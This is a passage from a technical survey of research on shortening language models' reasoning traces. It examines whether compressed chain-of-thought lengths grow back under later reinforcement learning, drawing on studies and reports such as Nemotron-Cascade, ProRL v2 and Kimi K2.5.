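*GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, makes the stronger claim that such damage may be permanent. The developers first fine-tuned their model on examples that taught it to write responses of up to 64,000 tokens. They then compared two reinforcement learning runs, one that kept that limit throughout and one that started at lower limits and worked up to it. In the staged run, outputs got shorter and accuracy fell early on, and the final stage at 64,000 tokens didn't make up the loss. The report calls the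 drop "irreversible" and attributes it to the model having "unlearned" its ability to write at length. However, the comparison used a smaller experimental model, not GLM-4.5 itself, and it shows only that the model did not recover within one run, which is much weaker evidence than "irreversible" suggests.

Xu and colleagues cite this claim as a reason to avoid short limits, but in 120 steps their own damaged model regained 8.3 of the 15.7 points it had lost, with a gain at each higher limit. Even the last limit was restrictive, since a 16,000-token limit cut off 55.7% of the original Qwen3-4B's responses when they evaluated it on AIME 2025. They never tested whether the model would recover fully if it could write as much as before. They also give no response lengths for the later stages of this run, so it is unclear whether the thinking grew back faster or more slowly than the accuracy.

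DeepScaleR is the main counterexample. Luo and colleagues started training under a tight length limit and still ended with a model far more accurate than the original. Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA came closer to repeating the GLM-4.5 comparison when they trained the distilled 7B model both with and without a first stage limited to 8,000 tokens. The run with that stage did no worse.

These results are compatible if the harm depends on how tight the limit is for the model. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a model that also started with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but its responses initially averaged only about 1,000 because its developers had not fine-tuned it on reasoning traces. After 300 steps, about 10% of responses were reaching the limit and accuracy had levelled off, so the developers raised the limit to 12,000. The 8,000-token limit was loose for this model and tight for DeepScaleR, and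 it would have been far tighter for a model used to writing 64,000 tokens. Nobody has varied the limit on one model to find out whether lasting damage occurs and, if so, at what limit it begins.

The effect of a length limit may also depend on how training treats responses that exceed it. In the experiments on Qwen3-4B, such responses counted as failures, so the update made them less likely. According to *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, DeepScaleR's developers later left cut-off responses out of the update when they trained a 14B model to write programs. They limited responses to 32,000 tokens in training, but the model's accuracy on a programming test rose from 57.9% to 60.6% when they raised the evaluation limit from 32,000 to 64,000. Cutting off long responses may therefore do less harm if training doesn't also penalize them.

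### Why the brevity may have lasted

The 1.5B model's traces may have stayed short because training never penalized the thinking section directly, though Xu and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. The thinking-free stages limited only the length of answers, and the thinking shortened because habits carried over from them. The model's accuracy with thinking rose at every stage, from 22.0% to 26.7%, 28.4% and 29.2%. If the lost text had contributed little, longer traces would have had no advantage when ordinary training began, so that training would not have brought them back. By contrast, a tight limit on the thinking itself also removes reasoning that the model needs, and an outcome reward then favours its return.

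SIRI offers some support. It applied its length limit directly to the same 1.5B model's thinking, and on every test set the model then regained more than half of the length it had lost. But SIRI used different problems and measured length on test sets, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

The Qwen3-4B results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Training didn't directly penalize this model's thinking either, and its average accuracy never fell. Yet its traces grew in the third thinking-free stage and probably again afterwards.

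The 1.5B model may instead have already been close to the length that training with an outcome reward would have produced. The control fell to 7,500 tokens and the treated model stayed between roughly 6,000 and 7,000, so both runs could have been settling at similar lengths. Xu and colleagues also compared the two models' weights in a two-dimensional projection and found that the thinking-free stages ended near the control's final position. This is weak evidence, since a two-dimensional projection discards most of the ways two models can differ.

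A direct test would be to use a length penalty to shorten the 1.5B model's thinking until its rollouts averaged 6,000 tokens, and then give it the same 472 steps of ordinary training. If the average rose well above 7,000 tokens, the indirect method would be the likely reason traces stayed short. If it stayed below 7,000, the more likely cause would be the model or the problems it was trained on.

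## Fine-tuning on short reasoning traces, then reinforcement learning

Several groups have fine-tuned models on short reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, but most of those models had never learned to reason at length. They therefore differ from shortened models, which wrote long traces until a developer fine-tuned them to write less. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had not learned long reasoning before it was fine-tuned on ordinary worked solutions. The 1.5B model did write long traces, and Arora and Zanette shortened them by fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct solutions.

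A shortened model probably still gives long traces some probability, while a model that never wrote them may have to find them by chance. If a model without long reasoning develops longer traces under an outcome reward, a shortened model should be able to as well. But a model without long reasoning may stay brief because it has no long traces to return to, so its brevity is weak evidence that a shortened model would also stay brief.

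### Length growth from a few long examples

Tsilivis and colleagues provide the clearest case of reasoning growing longer from a short start. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on half of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K training set, 95% of them without any reasoning, then trained it with GRPO on the other half, using 32 rollouts per problem. A correct answer in the right place earned 100 points, and a wrong answer could still earn 10 for correct formatting. An empty thinking section earned the same formatting points as a full one, so the reward didn't favour length directly.

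They plot response length without stating figures, but their sample responses give some idea of it. At the first step of reinforcement learning, the model answered a question about two people's ages 32 times. Many of the thinking sections contained only a placeholder, a date or nothing at all. One answer was correct, but its thinking section read "could not solve the problem", so it was presumably a lucky guess. By step 58, some responses worked through the arithmetic, and after about 120 steps nearly all of them did. One of these later responses has about 80 words, numbers and symbols, compared with 63 in the reference solution to the same problem. At step 4,676, a response to an easier problem has about 90, compared with 37 in its reference solution. A few samples can't establish the average length, but they fit the finding that length kept growing after the model had matched the accuracy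 of one trained on full reasoning.

The growth depended on the few long examples. When only 1% of the fine-tuning examples included reasoning, responses lengthened in almost every run, and in the two runs where they didn't, accuracy levelled off at a low value. With no such examples, reinforcement learning produced an accurate model from only two of the fine-tuning checkpoints, and even then responses did not get longer. Llama must have seen plenty of worked solutions in its original training, so fine-tuning can apparently suppress a style well enough that an outcome reward doesn't bring it back. This gives some reason to doubt that a shortened model would always return to long traces. However, the fine-tuning examples in the runs that stayed short had no reasoning at all, whereas compressed traces vary in length, so the model still has some longer ones to build on.

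Tsilivis and colleagues came closer to testing a shortened model when they repeated the experiment on MATH problems with the instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They believe Meta had already fine-tuned these models heavily on MATH, so the models could presumably write worked solutions before the researchers taught them to answer without them. Reinforcement learning made their responses longer again, and the models that had seen the least reasoning in fine-tuning gained the most accuracy relative to where they started. In one run with the 8B model, fine-tuned on 1% reasoning examples, the longer responses at step 181 no longer followed the fine-tuning format. The model seems to have returned to a way of answering it knew before this fine-tuning, rather than learned from the few long examples.

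This is a kind of regrowth, but the conditions strongly favoured it. The fine-tuning had removed the reasoning entirely and left most answers wrong, so longer responses had a large advantage. That advantage is usually much smaller in a compressed reasoning model. The reasoning that came back was also ordinary step-by-step working, far shorter than the traces of a model like the 1.5B one.

Reinforcement learning couldn't make up for reasoning that a model had never learned. The same researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to multiply numbers. When the numbers had seven digits and 10% of the examples showed the working, none of three runs learned to reproduce the working, and reinforcement learning then failed too. In the parity task, starting reinforcement learning too early sometimes produced longer responses that were still wrong, so added length alone isn't evidence of useful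 reasoning.

### Why a well-learned shorter answer can last

In a 15-bit variant of the parity task, Tsilivis and colleagues added partial working as an option between full working and guessing the answer. One tenth of the training examples showed every step in 15 tokens, another tenth skipped every other step and took 8 tokens, and the rest gave only the answer. Partial working is harder to learn because each step combines two new bits instead of one. The model learned full working early in its initial training and partial working much later.

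They then took checkpoints from steps 5,000 and 50,000 of the initial training and trained each with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The early checkpoint came to write almost only full working. The late one reached 100% accuracy with a mixture of full and partial working. Selection predicts this, because by step 50,000 both kinds of working led to correct answers and the reward favored neither.

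A length penalty had opposite effects on the two checkpoints. The reward was again the correctness score $c$ minus a linear penalty:

$$R = c - 0.4\,\frac{L}{15}$$

The average rewards for the three kinds of response follow from how often each one is correct:

| Response | Tokens | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Partial working | 8 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
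| Answer only | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Training made the late checkpoint both accurate and brief but failed on the early one, which Tsilivis and colleagues say was because the early checkpoint hadn't learned partial working. This explains why the model couldn't move to the 8-token answers, but it doesn't quite explain why the model didn't settle on full working, which still received a higher average reward than guessing. The penalty had cut that advantage from about 0.5 to 0.13, which may have been too little to make up for how rarely the model produced full working.

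The experiment suggests that a shortened model's traces should stay short under an outcome reward if the model is as accurate with short traces as with long ones. Fine-tuning on short traces can make a model much less accurate, as it did with Arora and Zanette's 7B model, which lost nearly two thirds of its AIME24 accuracy. If that model were trained further with an outcome reward, its traces on hard problems should grow considerably.

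### Short and long starts compared

Two papers from the first half of 2025 compare fine-tuning on short and long reasoning traces as starting points for reinforcement learning. Neither paper's models reasoned at length before fine-tuning, so the ones fine-tuned on short traces had never learned to do so.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems. The long traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and the short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model that writes ordinary worked solutions. They sampled 32 to 256 solutions per problem and kept the correct ones. With long traces, accuracy on MATH500 passed 70% and was still rising after 3.5 billion tokens of fine-tuning. With short traces, it levelled off below 55%, and increasing the data from about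 0.25 to 1.5 billion tokens added only about 3 points.

Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of the long-trace models on MATH500 by more than 3 points but barely changed that of the short-trace models. Yeo and colleagues conclude that short traces make further improvement harder. Their comparison plots only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the short traces grew. The reward also depended on length: it was higher for shorter correct answers and lower for shorter wrong ones, with a further penalty for repetition. It therefore favored keeping answers short in a model whose short answers were often correct. A reward based only on correctness might have changed such a model more.

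In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2025) of Tsinghua University used a reward much closer to a plain outcome reward. A response earned 1 if it was correct and ended within 4,096 tokens, and 0 otherwise. They fine-tuned the base Qwen2.5-1.5B model on fewer than a thousand examples and then trained it with GRPO. For mathematics, the short examples were the step-by-step solutions supplied with the MATH data, and the long ones were DeepSeek-R1's traces. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

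| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After 100 steps | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 23.8% | 58.2% | – |
| 900 short solutions | 29.8% | 53.0% | – |
| 690 long traces | 18.4% | 55.4% | 58.0% (step 150) |
| 690 long traces, 15 passes over the data | 42.6% | 41.6% | – |
| 50,000 long traces | 27.8% | 54.6% | 57.2% (step 300) |
| Qwen's own instruct version | 55.0% | 59.8% | 60.4% (step 150) |

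The model first fine-tuned on short traces improved by 23 points here, unlike Llama-3.1-8B with the same start. After 100 steps, though, only the model that had gone over the same traces 15 times had lower accuracy. The base model did better without either kind of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Zeng and colleagues in which fine-tuning on short reasoning led to worse results than training the base model directly.

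Tsilivis and colleagues later found more evidence that models can improve after starting with short reasoning. Their Llama models started from answers with little or no reasoning and improved a great deal. In the experiment by Yeo and colleagues, the short-trace models that hardly improved already wrote complete solutions, so they could no longer raise their accuracy easily by adding missing steps. They would have needed to learn new habits, such as checking an answer or trying another approach.

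### Whether the starting length persists

On MATH, the starting length made little difference to the final one. Chen and colleagues report that all their main models converged towards 60% accuracy and responses of about 700 tokens, much like Qwen's instruct version. Models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces must have shortened their responses a good deal, since they tended to exceed the response limit when evaluated after fine-tuning. Responses presumably grew in models fine-tuned on the solutions supplied with MATH, which mostly run to a paragraph or two.

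The results on logic puzzles were different. Using knights-and-knaves puzzles like those in *Logic-RL*, the researchers fine-tuned the model on either about 760 of DeepSeek-R1's traces or 900 short solutions written by a program. The fine-tuning puzzles involved two or three people, and the reinforcement learning puzzles involved three to seven. Every version began below 5% accuracy. The version fine-tuned on R1's traces reached 82.0% after 125 steps, with responses of more than 2,000 tokens. The other versions, including the one fine-tuned on short solutions, ended with lower accuracy and shorter responses. This is the clearest case of fine-tuning on short solutions holding a model back when the reward has no length term, although the 4,096-token limit applied to all versions.

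The difference may arise because the base model already had a workable way of solving MATH problems but not the puzzles, of which it solved only 1%. The opening words of responses offer some evidence for this. DeepSeek-R1's traces typically begin with "Okay" or "Alright", while Qwen's own solutions often begin with phrases such as "To determine" or "To find". When Chen and colleagues trained the long start on MATH, Qwen's own openings returned after about 100 steps, as performance was close to levelling off. They conclude that fine-tuning had changed the model's style only temporarily. Opening words are a crude measure of style, but the shift is consistent with the convergence in length.

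The small Qwen model went back to solutions of several hundred tokens. A shortened reasoning model that reverted in the same way would go back to traces of many thousands of tokens, undoing the compression.

Another measurement suggests that any regrowth may start slowly. Chen and colleagues measured how much training changed token probabilities at different positions in a response. Fine-tuning changed the early tokens much more than reinforcement learning did, and reinforcement learning changed the final tokens first and reached the early ones only near the end of the run. They suggest that reward is a poor signal of whether an early token was good until the model has learned to complete the response well. If a shortened model's first sentence sets up a brief solution, that habit might survive many steps of further training.

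Fine-tuning can also make a style too rigid to change. The model trained for 15 passes on the 690 long traces had almost no fine-tuning error left, and its accuracy then fell by one point over 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers say that this model explored very little. A model fine-tuned equally hard on short traces might stay short simply because its rollouts would be too similar for reinforcement learning to select among. This would be a poor way to keep reasoning short, because the model would also stop improving.

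Reinforcement learning doesn't always shorten the responses of models that start with long traces, either. Yeo and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long traces, then trained them with a plain reward for correct answers. Both models' responses grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token context limit, and accuracy fell. The experiments differ in model, algorithm, limit and training data, so there is no single explanation for why long traces grew for one group and shrank to 700 tokens for the other. The tighter limit of 4,096 tokens probably contributed to the shrinking, since responses in DeepSeek-R1's style would often have exceeded it and earned no reward.

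The added length in the longer-running models was not always reasoning. Yeo and colleagues found that, with enough training under their length-dependent reward, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used "alternatively" less often, which they took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. On the logic puzzles, "wait" vanished from the long start's responses between steps 20 and 40, yet the responses remained long and accuracy kept rising. Counts of such words evidently don't have to follow length, although they did so closely in Xiaomi's model and in SIRI.

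### A shortened model with the pressure left on

None of these comparisons fine-tunes a long-reasoning model on shortened traces and then trains it with an outcome reward alone. *Correct, Concise and Complete*, by Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues at Amazon, comes close, but it still penalizes length during reinforcement learning. It starts with long-reasoning models, mainly Qwen3-8B, and prepares short fine-tuning data in two ways. One method samples eight solutions per problem and keeps the shortest correct one. The other leaves the thinking section unchanged and removes the summary that normally follows it, so the model goes straight from thinking to the final answer.

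They then trained each version with GRPO for 50 steps. A correct response lost reward in proportion to how much of it came after the correct answer first appeared:

$$R = R_C - \frac{L - L_{\text{first}}}{L}$$

Here $R_C$ is the reward for correctness and format, $L$ is the response's full length, and $L_{\text{first}}$ is its length up to where the correct answer first appears. Wrong responses had no length penalty. If the correct answer first appears after 3,000 tokens and the response continues to 5,000, the penalty is 0.4. A response that reaches the answer only at its end has no penalty, however long it is.

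The penalty unintentionally rewards delaying the answer. If the model reasons for 8,000 tokens before it first states the answer and then continues for the same 2,000, the penalty falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Delaying the answer evidently wasn't the main thing the models learned in 50 steps, because their responses got shorter, but they might learn to do it more in a longer run.

The paper also includes a control that most compression studies lack, Qwen3-8B trained with the same penalty but without the fine-tuning. The averages cover seven test sets in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects.

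| Qwen3-8B | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8,295 | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuned on shortest correct solutions | 7,536 | 69.7% |
| Same, then reinforcement learning | 6,344 | 69.0% |
| Fine-tuned without summaries | 7,475 | 70.1% |
| Same, then reinforcement learning | 5,918 | 68.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning | 6,303 | 68.8% |

Average response length never grew back in these runs. But fine-tuning on the shortest solutions had no lasting effect on length. It initially shortened responses by 759 tokens, but after reinforcement learning that model's responses were 41 tokens longer than the control's.

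Removing summaries had a more lasting effect. It saved 820 tokens at first, and the final model's responses were still 385 tokens shorter than the control's, a little under half of the initial saving. A summary written after the reasoning can't help the model find the answer, so an outcome reward is unlikely to bring it back. The penalty also discourages such summaries directly, which may be why the control closed part of the gap.

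Rakotonirina and colleagues nevertheless consider the fine-tuning stage crucial, because it improved a score that combines accuracy and length. The score counts only correct answers shorter than a given number of tokens and averages the result over many thresholds. After reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned on its shortest solutions scored 75.5 and the control scored 73.2, although their average lengths were almost equal. Fine-tuning may have changed which responses were short, for example by shortening correct answers while a few others ran longer. If so, it had a lasting effect that average length does not show.

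The same paper already has most of what a direct test would need. One of its baselines trains the original Qwen3-8B with only a 16,000-token limit, which the researchers treat as equivalent to having no length penalty. Training the two fine-tuned versions the same way and comparing them with this baseline would show whether their reductions in length last when only correctness is rewarded. The test would need stronger compression, because fine-tuning on the shortest solutions reduced length by only 9%, too little to measure reliably what share of the reduction is lost. It would also need more than 50 steps, because regrowth can start late, as it did in Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL.

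## Long training pipelines at NVIDIA and Moonshot AI

Commercial developers usually train a model through several stages of reinforcement learning, each with its own training problems, reward and token limit. If an early stage shortens the model's reasoning, training may continue for thousands of steps without rewarding brevity. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, reasoning got much shorter early on and then grew again. NVIDIA, in ProRL v2, and Moonshot AI, in Kimi K2.5, alternate between training with and without pressure to shorten responses, but neither company shows how length changed when the pressure was added or removed.

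### Nemotron-Cascade

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nemotron-Cascade* how NVIDIA trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models, with DeepSeek-R1-0528 as the teacher, and then ran five stages of reinforcement learning. They tracked the 8B model's reasoning on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 454 programming-contest problems.

| Stage | Main reward | Response limit (tokens) | Reasoning length | Accuracy |
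|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | – | – | – | 56.7% |
| Human preferences | Predicted human preference | 12,000 | Much shorter | 67.2% |
| Instruction following | Instructions obeyed | 8,000 | About 20% shorter | 66.7% |
| Mathematics | Correct answer | 24,000, 32,000, then 40,000 | Longer | 67.4% |
| Programming | All tests passed | 44,000–48,000 | Longer | 71.5% |
| Software repair | Similarity to a human fix | 16,000 | Not reported | 71.1% |

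The later stages lengthened the reasoning again. Wang and colleagues plot the token counts but do not state them, so there is no exact figure for the share of the saving that was lost.

The early shortening did not come from an explicit length penalty. In the preference stage, a reward model with 72 billion parameters scored the answers. NVIDIA had trained it on 82,000 pairs of responses, in each of which one was better, so that the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two responses predict which one people prefer:

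$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

A response that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. The reward model was normally given only the final answer, so it couldn't reward a short trace directly. Wang and colleagues say that the stage reduced repetition and wordiness, and that the thinking got shorter on simpler questions. This carried over to programming problems, although the stage included no mathematics or competitive programming.

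Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the 12,000-token limit also encouraged brevity. If the model was still thinking when it reached the limit, the reward model received the whole unfinished response and typically gave it a low score. The team ran no version without the limit, so it's unclear how much of the shortening came from the preferences.

A preference reward can also make responses longer. When the same recipe was applied to an older 7B reasoning model, a small reward model raised the scores mainly by lengthening responses, while the 72B reward model kept length much more stable. The older model had already been trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, so it may have had less padding to remove than a freshly fine-tuned one.

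The instruction-following stage trained the 8B model, which can answer with or without a thinking section, only on responses without one. Its thinking still got about a fifth shorter. Xu and colleagues saw the same carry-over when they trained Qwen3-4B on thinking-free prompts, although they rewarded correct answers, while this stage rewarded obeying instructions such as a word limit.

### How the mathematics stage changed length

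The mathematics stage began by shortening responses further. At the 24,000-token limit, typically 30% to 50% of responses were unfinished at first, but only about 15% were unfinished after about 100 steps. Wang and colleagues left unfinished responses out of the update at this limit, so training did not penalize them. The shortening therefore came from training on finished responses, presumably because the shorter ones were correct more often and so were reinforced more.

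Wang and colleagues then raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, where unfinished responses earned nothing, and finally to 40,000. They describe the last increase as an explicit incentive to use more tokens. That overstates it, because a higher limit permits long responses but doesn't reward them. On AIME problems that an early checkpoint had solved at most 30% of the time, the last increase raised accuracy from 30% to 40%. Accuracy on easier problems was already close to its ceiling. These results fit the idea that longer rollouts become more common where they still produce extra correct answers, but without lengths for each limit, they don't show that this happened.

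On programming problems, the mathematics stage made the model's responses longer again but raised its score by only 0.7 points. The programming stage added another 4.1 points, and Wang and colleagues link the gains on hard problems to much longer reasoning on those problems. Perhaps the model learned to reason longer on mathematics and did the same on programming before it had learned to benefit from it.

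The preference stage's other effects lasted better. On ArenaHard, where a judge model rates answers to open-ended requests, the 8B model rose from 70.0 to 90.1 in that stage and finished at 87.9. By analogy with the share of the saving lost, the later stages lost

$$\frac{90.1 - 87.9}{90.1 - 70.0} \approx 11\%$$

of the gain. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning forgets little because behaviour that still earns a reward keeps appearing in the rollouts. By that argument, nothing protects brevity under a reward for correct answers. But their length measurements come only from programming, which the later stages trained directly. The model's reasoning on ordinary requests may have stayed short.

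### What Nemotron-Cascade can't separate

When the mathematics stage began, Wang and colleagues changed the problems, the reward, the length limit and the treatment of unfinished responses. They also raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, from 0.6 to 1.0, partly to restore the variety that the instruction-following stage had reduced. Any of these changes could have affected response length.

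The missing control is the fine-tuned model after the same mathematics and programming stages but without the preference stage. Wang and colleagues had most of the material for this comparison. In an early version of the pipeline, they trained on mathematics and programming before preferences and instructions. They changed the order because starting from the preference-trained model gave better results in fewer steps. They also found that skipping the instruction-following stage before mathematics made little difference to the results, but they report no lengths for either variant.

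The order of the training stages presumably matters a good deal for length, because no later stage can undo a shortening stage that comes last. NVIDIA put its shortening stage early to help the mathematics training, so lasting brevity was not its main aim.

Other researchers could now measure the regrowth directly, because NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade-8B Intermediate ckpts* (2025) provides the 8B model as it was after fine-tuning and after each of the first four reinforcement learning stages. The page lists accuracy but no token counts. Without any new training, researchers could run all five checkpoints on the same problems with the same length limit and calculate what share of the saving was lost. They would still lack the uncompressed control.

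The later pipeline in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* covers more subjects and adds distillation from the best intermediate checkpoint for each subject, to recover scores that other stages have lowered. A developer could perhaps recover brevity in the same way by using a short-reasoning checkpoint as the teacher, though a long-reasoning teacher might bring the length back.

### ProRL v2

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced ProRL v2 in August to find out how long reinforcement learning can keep improving a model. They trained the 1.5B model for more than 3,000 steps in five subject areas. They list long, wordy outputs among the faults of conventional training and present a scheduled length penalty as the remedy.

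NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* gives the formula. For a response of $L$ tokens and a context limit of $L_{\max}$, the length term is

$$\eta(L) = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min}}{2}\left[1 + \cos\left(\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)\right]$$

and the reward while the penalty is on is

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + w\,\eta(L)$$

where $w$ sets the strength. The term falls from $\eta_{\max}$ for an empty response to $\eta_{\min}$ at the limit. Suppose these are 0 and −1 and the limit is 8,000 tokens. A response of 2,000 tokens then gets −0.15, one of 4,000 gets −0.5 and one of 6,000 gets −0.85.

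The curve is steepest in the middle. Cutting a response from 5,000 to 4,000 tokens gains 0.19 points before weighting, but cutting one from 8,000 to 7,000 gains only 0.04. The incentive to shorten is therefore weakest for very short and very long responses. The linear penalty described earlier subtracts the same amount for every token.

NVIDIA's length term, as written, applies to wrong answers too. NVIDIA also discards problems on which the rollouts are all correct or all wrong, but doesn't specify whether this happens before the length term is added. If it does, the penalty never applies to problems the model has mastered, which are the only ones Xiaomi's penalty applied to.

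NVIDIA switches the penalty on and off at regular intervals, for example on for 100 updates and off for 500. NVIDIA says a permanent penalty could trap the model at short or fixed lengths, and that cycling lets both accuracy and token efficiency improve. The post reports accuracy before and after long training, but it doesn't support these claims with a length curve across the switches or a run with the penalty always on or always off.

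An interval of 500 updates seems long enough for reasoning length to regrow substantially, because Xiaomi's larger model regained about half the length it had first cut in 145 steps without a length penalty. The comparison is loose, since the models and batches differ and the context limit in ProRL v2 applied throughout.

NVIDIA's recipe also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which could slow regrowth or allow it, depending on when the copy is replaced. NVIDIA replaces it with the current model every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if progress stalls. A copy made just after a length-penalty phase reasons briefly, so staying close to it holds length down. If the copy is made late in an unpenalized phase, it already includes the regrowth. Because the length penalty is on for only a sixth of the time, replacements at random moments would usually fall in an unpenalized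 phase.

NVIDIA also halved the training context, from 16,000 tokens in the first version of ProRL to 8,000 in the second. So even with reasoning lengths for both models, one couldn't attribute a difference to the scheduled penalty alone.

### More rollouts instead of more steps

Only NVIDIA's follow-up paper, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, gives token counts. NVIDIA continued training the 3,000-step model with the usual 16 rollouts per problem and, separately, with 512, a method it calls BroRL.

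| Continued training | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics: score and tokens | Programming: score and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 rollouts | 535 | 134 | 62.0; 16,506 | 52.7; 26,808 |
| 512 rollouts | 419 | 394 | 63.7; 15,760 | 56.6; 26,090 |

NVIDIA concludes that adding steps typically increases token use and that adding rollouts avoids this. The token counts don't establish either claim. NVIDIA reports no count for the 3,000-step model that both runs started from, so both could have lengthened its responses, or both could have shortened them. The runs' counts also differ by only 4.5% on mathematics and 2.7% on programming, and the run with 512 rollouts had almost three times as many hours of training.

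More rollouts make rare responses easier to find during training. If one response in 1,000 has an unusual length, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. NVIDIA suggests that the larger group contains more short, correct solutions. It would include rare long ones just as easily, so BroRL could speed up regrowth if a compressed model needed them to solve hard problems.

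The counts also cast doubt on NVIDIA's claim that the scheduled penalty keeps outputs concise. If the counts are averages per response, the model wrote about twice its 8,000-token training context on mathematics and more than three times that on programming, so training on short responses evidently did not ensure short outputs in evaluation.

NVIDIA may since have moved away from the scheduled penalty. Its guide to running the method, *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL*, doesn't include it. The guide's example settings apply a token limit throughout training, and a response that reaches the limit without stopping gets no reward. NVIDIA gives no reason for the change, so it may have left the penalty out only to simplify the guide.

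### Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, describes an alternating method called Toggle in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). It switches every $m$ training iterations between a phase with a token budget and a phase with the ordinary reward. With $c$ again the score for correctness, the reward in the budget phase is

$$R = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } \bar{c} < c_{\min} \text{ or } L \le B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

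where $\bar{c}$ is the share of rollouts for the problem that are correct, $c_{\min}$ is a threshold and $B$ is the budget for that problem. The budget therefore applies only once the model solves the problem often enough. In the other phase $R = c$, and the model can write up to the maximum length. Moonshot doesn't state the threshold or how many iterations a phase lasts.

Moonshot sets each budget at the start of training, using a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's own correct responses, and keeps that budget fixed. Suppose eight correct rollouts range from 4,000 to 14,000 tokens and the budget is their median, 8,000. The four shorter ones earn 1 and the four longer ones earn 0. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If training later halves all eight lengths, every rollout fits the budget, all the advantages are zero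 and the pressure to shorten responses stops. Xiaomi's penalty would continue to favor shorter responses because it compares each rollout with the current median. Toggle's fixed budget makes a collapse from excessive compression less likely, though Moonshot doesn't test this.

Regrowth in the unrestricted phase would have to start on problems with mixed results, as in Xiaomi's loops. GRPO's length bias couldn't cause it, because Moonshot divides by the total number of tokens in the batch.

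Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, and reports that it reduced output tokens by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Training on mathematics and programming alone also shortened responses on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer.

These measurements were taken after alternating training, so they are better evidence of a lasting saving than a figure from the end of a single compression run. However, the 25% to 30% figure would show the saving left after regrowth only if training ended with an unrestricted phase rather than a budget phase. Moonshot doesn't specify which phase came last or plot length across the phases. It also doesn't report results for a version of K2 Thinking given the same extra training with the ordinary reward, so the size of Toggle's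 effect is uncertain.

The finished K2.5 showed a smaller reduction in output length than the test of Toggle on K2 Thinking. Moonshot reports average output for both models on seven benchmarks. K2.5 averaged 25,000 tokens against K2 Thinking's 30,000 on AIME 2025, and 18,000 against 25,000 on LiveCodeBench. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, it averaged 36,000 against 37,000, and on GPQA-Diamond it wrote slightly more than the older model. The sum of the seven averages fell by about 16%, while accuracy rose on every benchmark. K2.5 also had further pre-training on text and images and new fine-tuning data, so neither change can be attributed to Toggle alone.

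Moonshot says it lifts the budget to avoid what it calls length-overfitting, in which models trained under rigid budgets often can't make good use of more tokens later and fall back on truncated reasoning. It publishes no data for this. A tight limit doesn't always fix length, since Hou and colleagues' model wrote far more than its training limit when allowed, though writing more doesn't mean using the extra tokens well. Chen and colleagues' results at NVIDIA give Moonshot's claim some support, because their run with rising limits ended well ahead of the one that stayed at 8,000 tokens. To show that alternation solves the problem, Moonshot would have to compare Toggle with a run that kept the same budgets in force throughout.

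## Keeping the length limit in force throughout training

In Xiaomi's loops and in SIRI, reasoning grew back after developers eased the pressure on length. Length can also grow under a constant limit, though only up to that limit. The clearest case is NVIDIA's *DLER*, which trained the 1.5B model and the distilled 7B model under a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens. Responses shortened quickly, then gradually lengthened until, according to NVIDIA, the model was making full use of the limit. The finished models still wrote 77% and 69% fewer tokens than the originals.

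### A fall, then a rise

The researchers used DeepScaleR's problems in batches of 512, with 16 rollouts per problem. At the start, nearly half of the problems received no reward on any rollout, mostly because all 16 ran past the limit, so the model learned nothing from them. The training signal came from problems the model sometimes finished in time, where the limit favoured shorter rollouts.

Ordinary GRPO handled this badly because it divides advantages by the spread of rewards for each problem, which magnifies rare successes. If 1 rollout in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9, but if 8 succeed, each has an advantage of 1. Under a tight limit, a lone success may just be an unusually short response that happened to be right. NVIDIA divided by the spread over the whole batch instead, so the lone success counts only 1.9 times as much as each of the eight. Accuracy on AIME24 kept falling under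 GRPO, but with the batch-wide spread it began to recover after about 100 steps.

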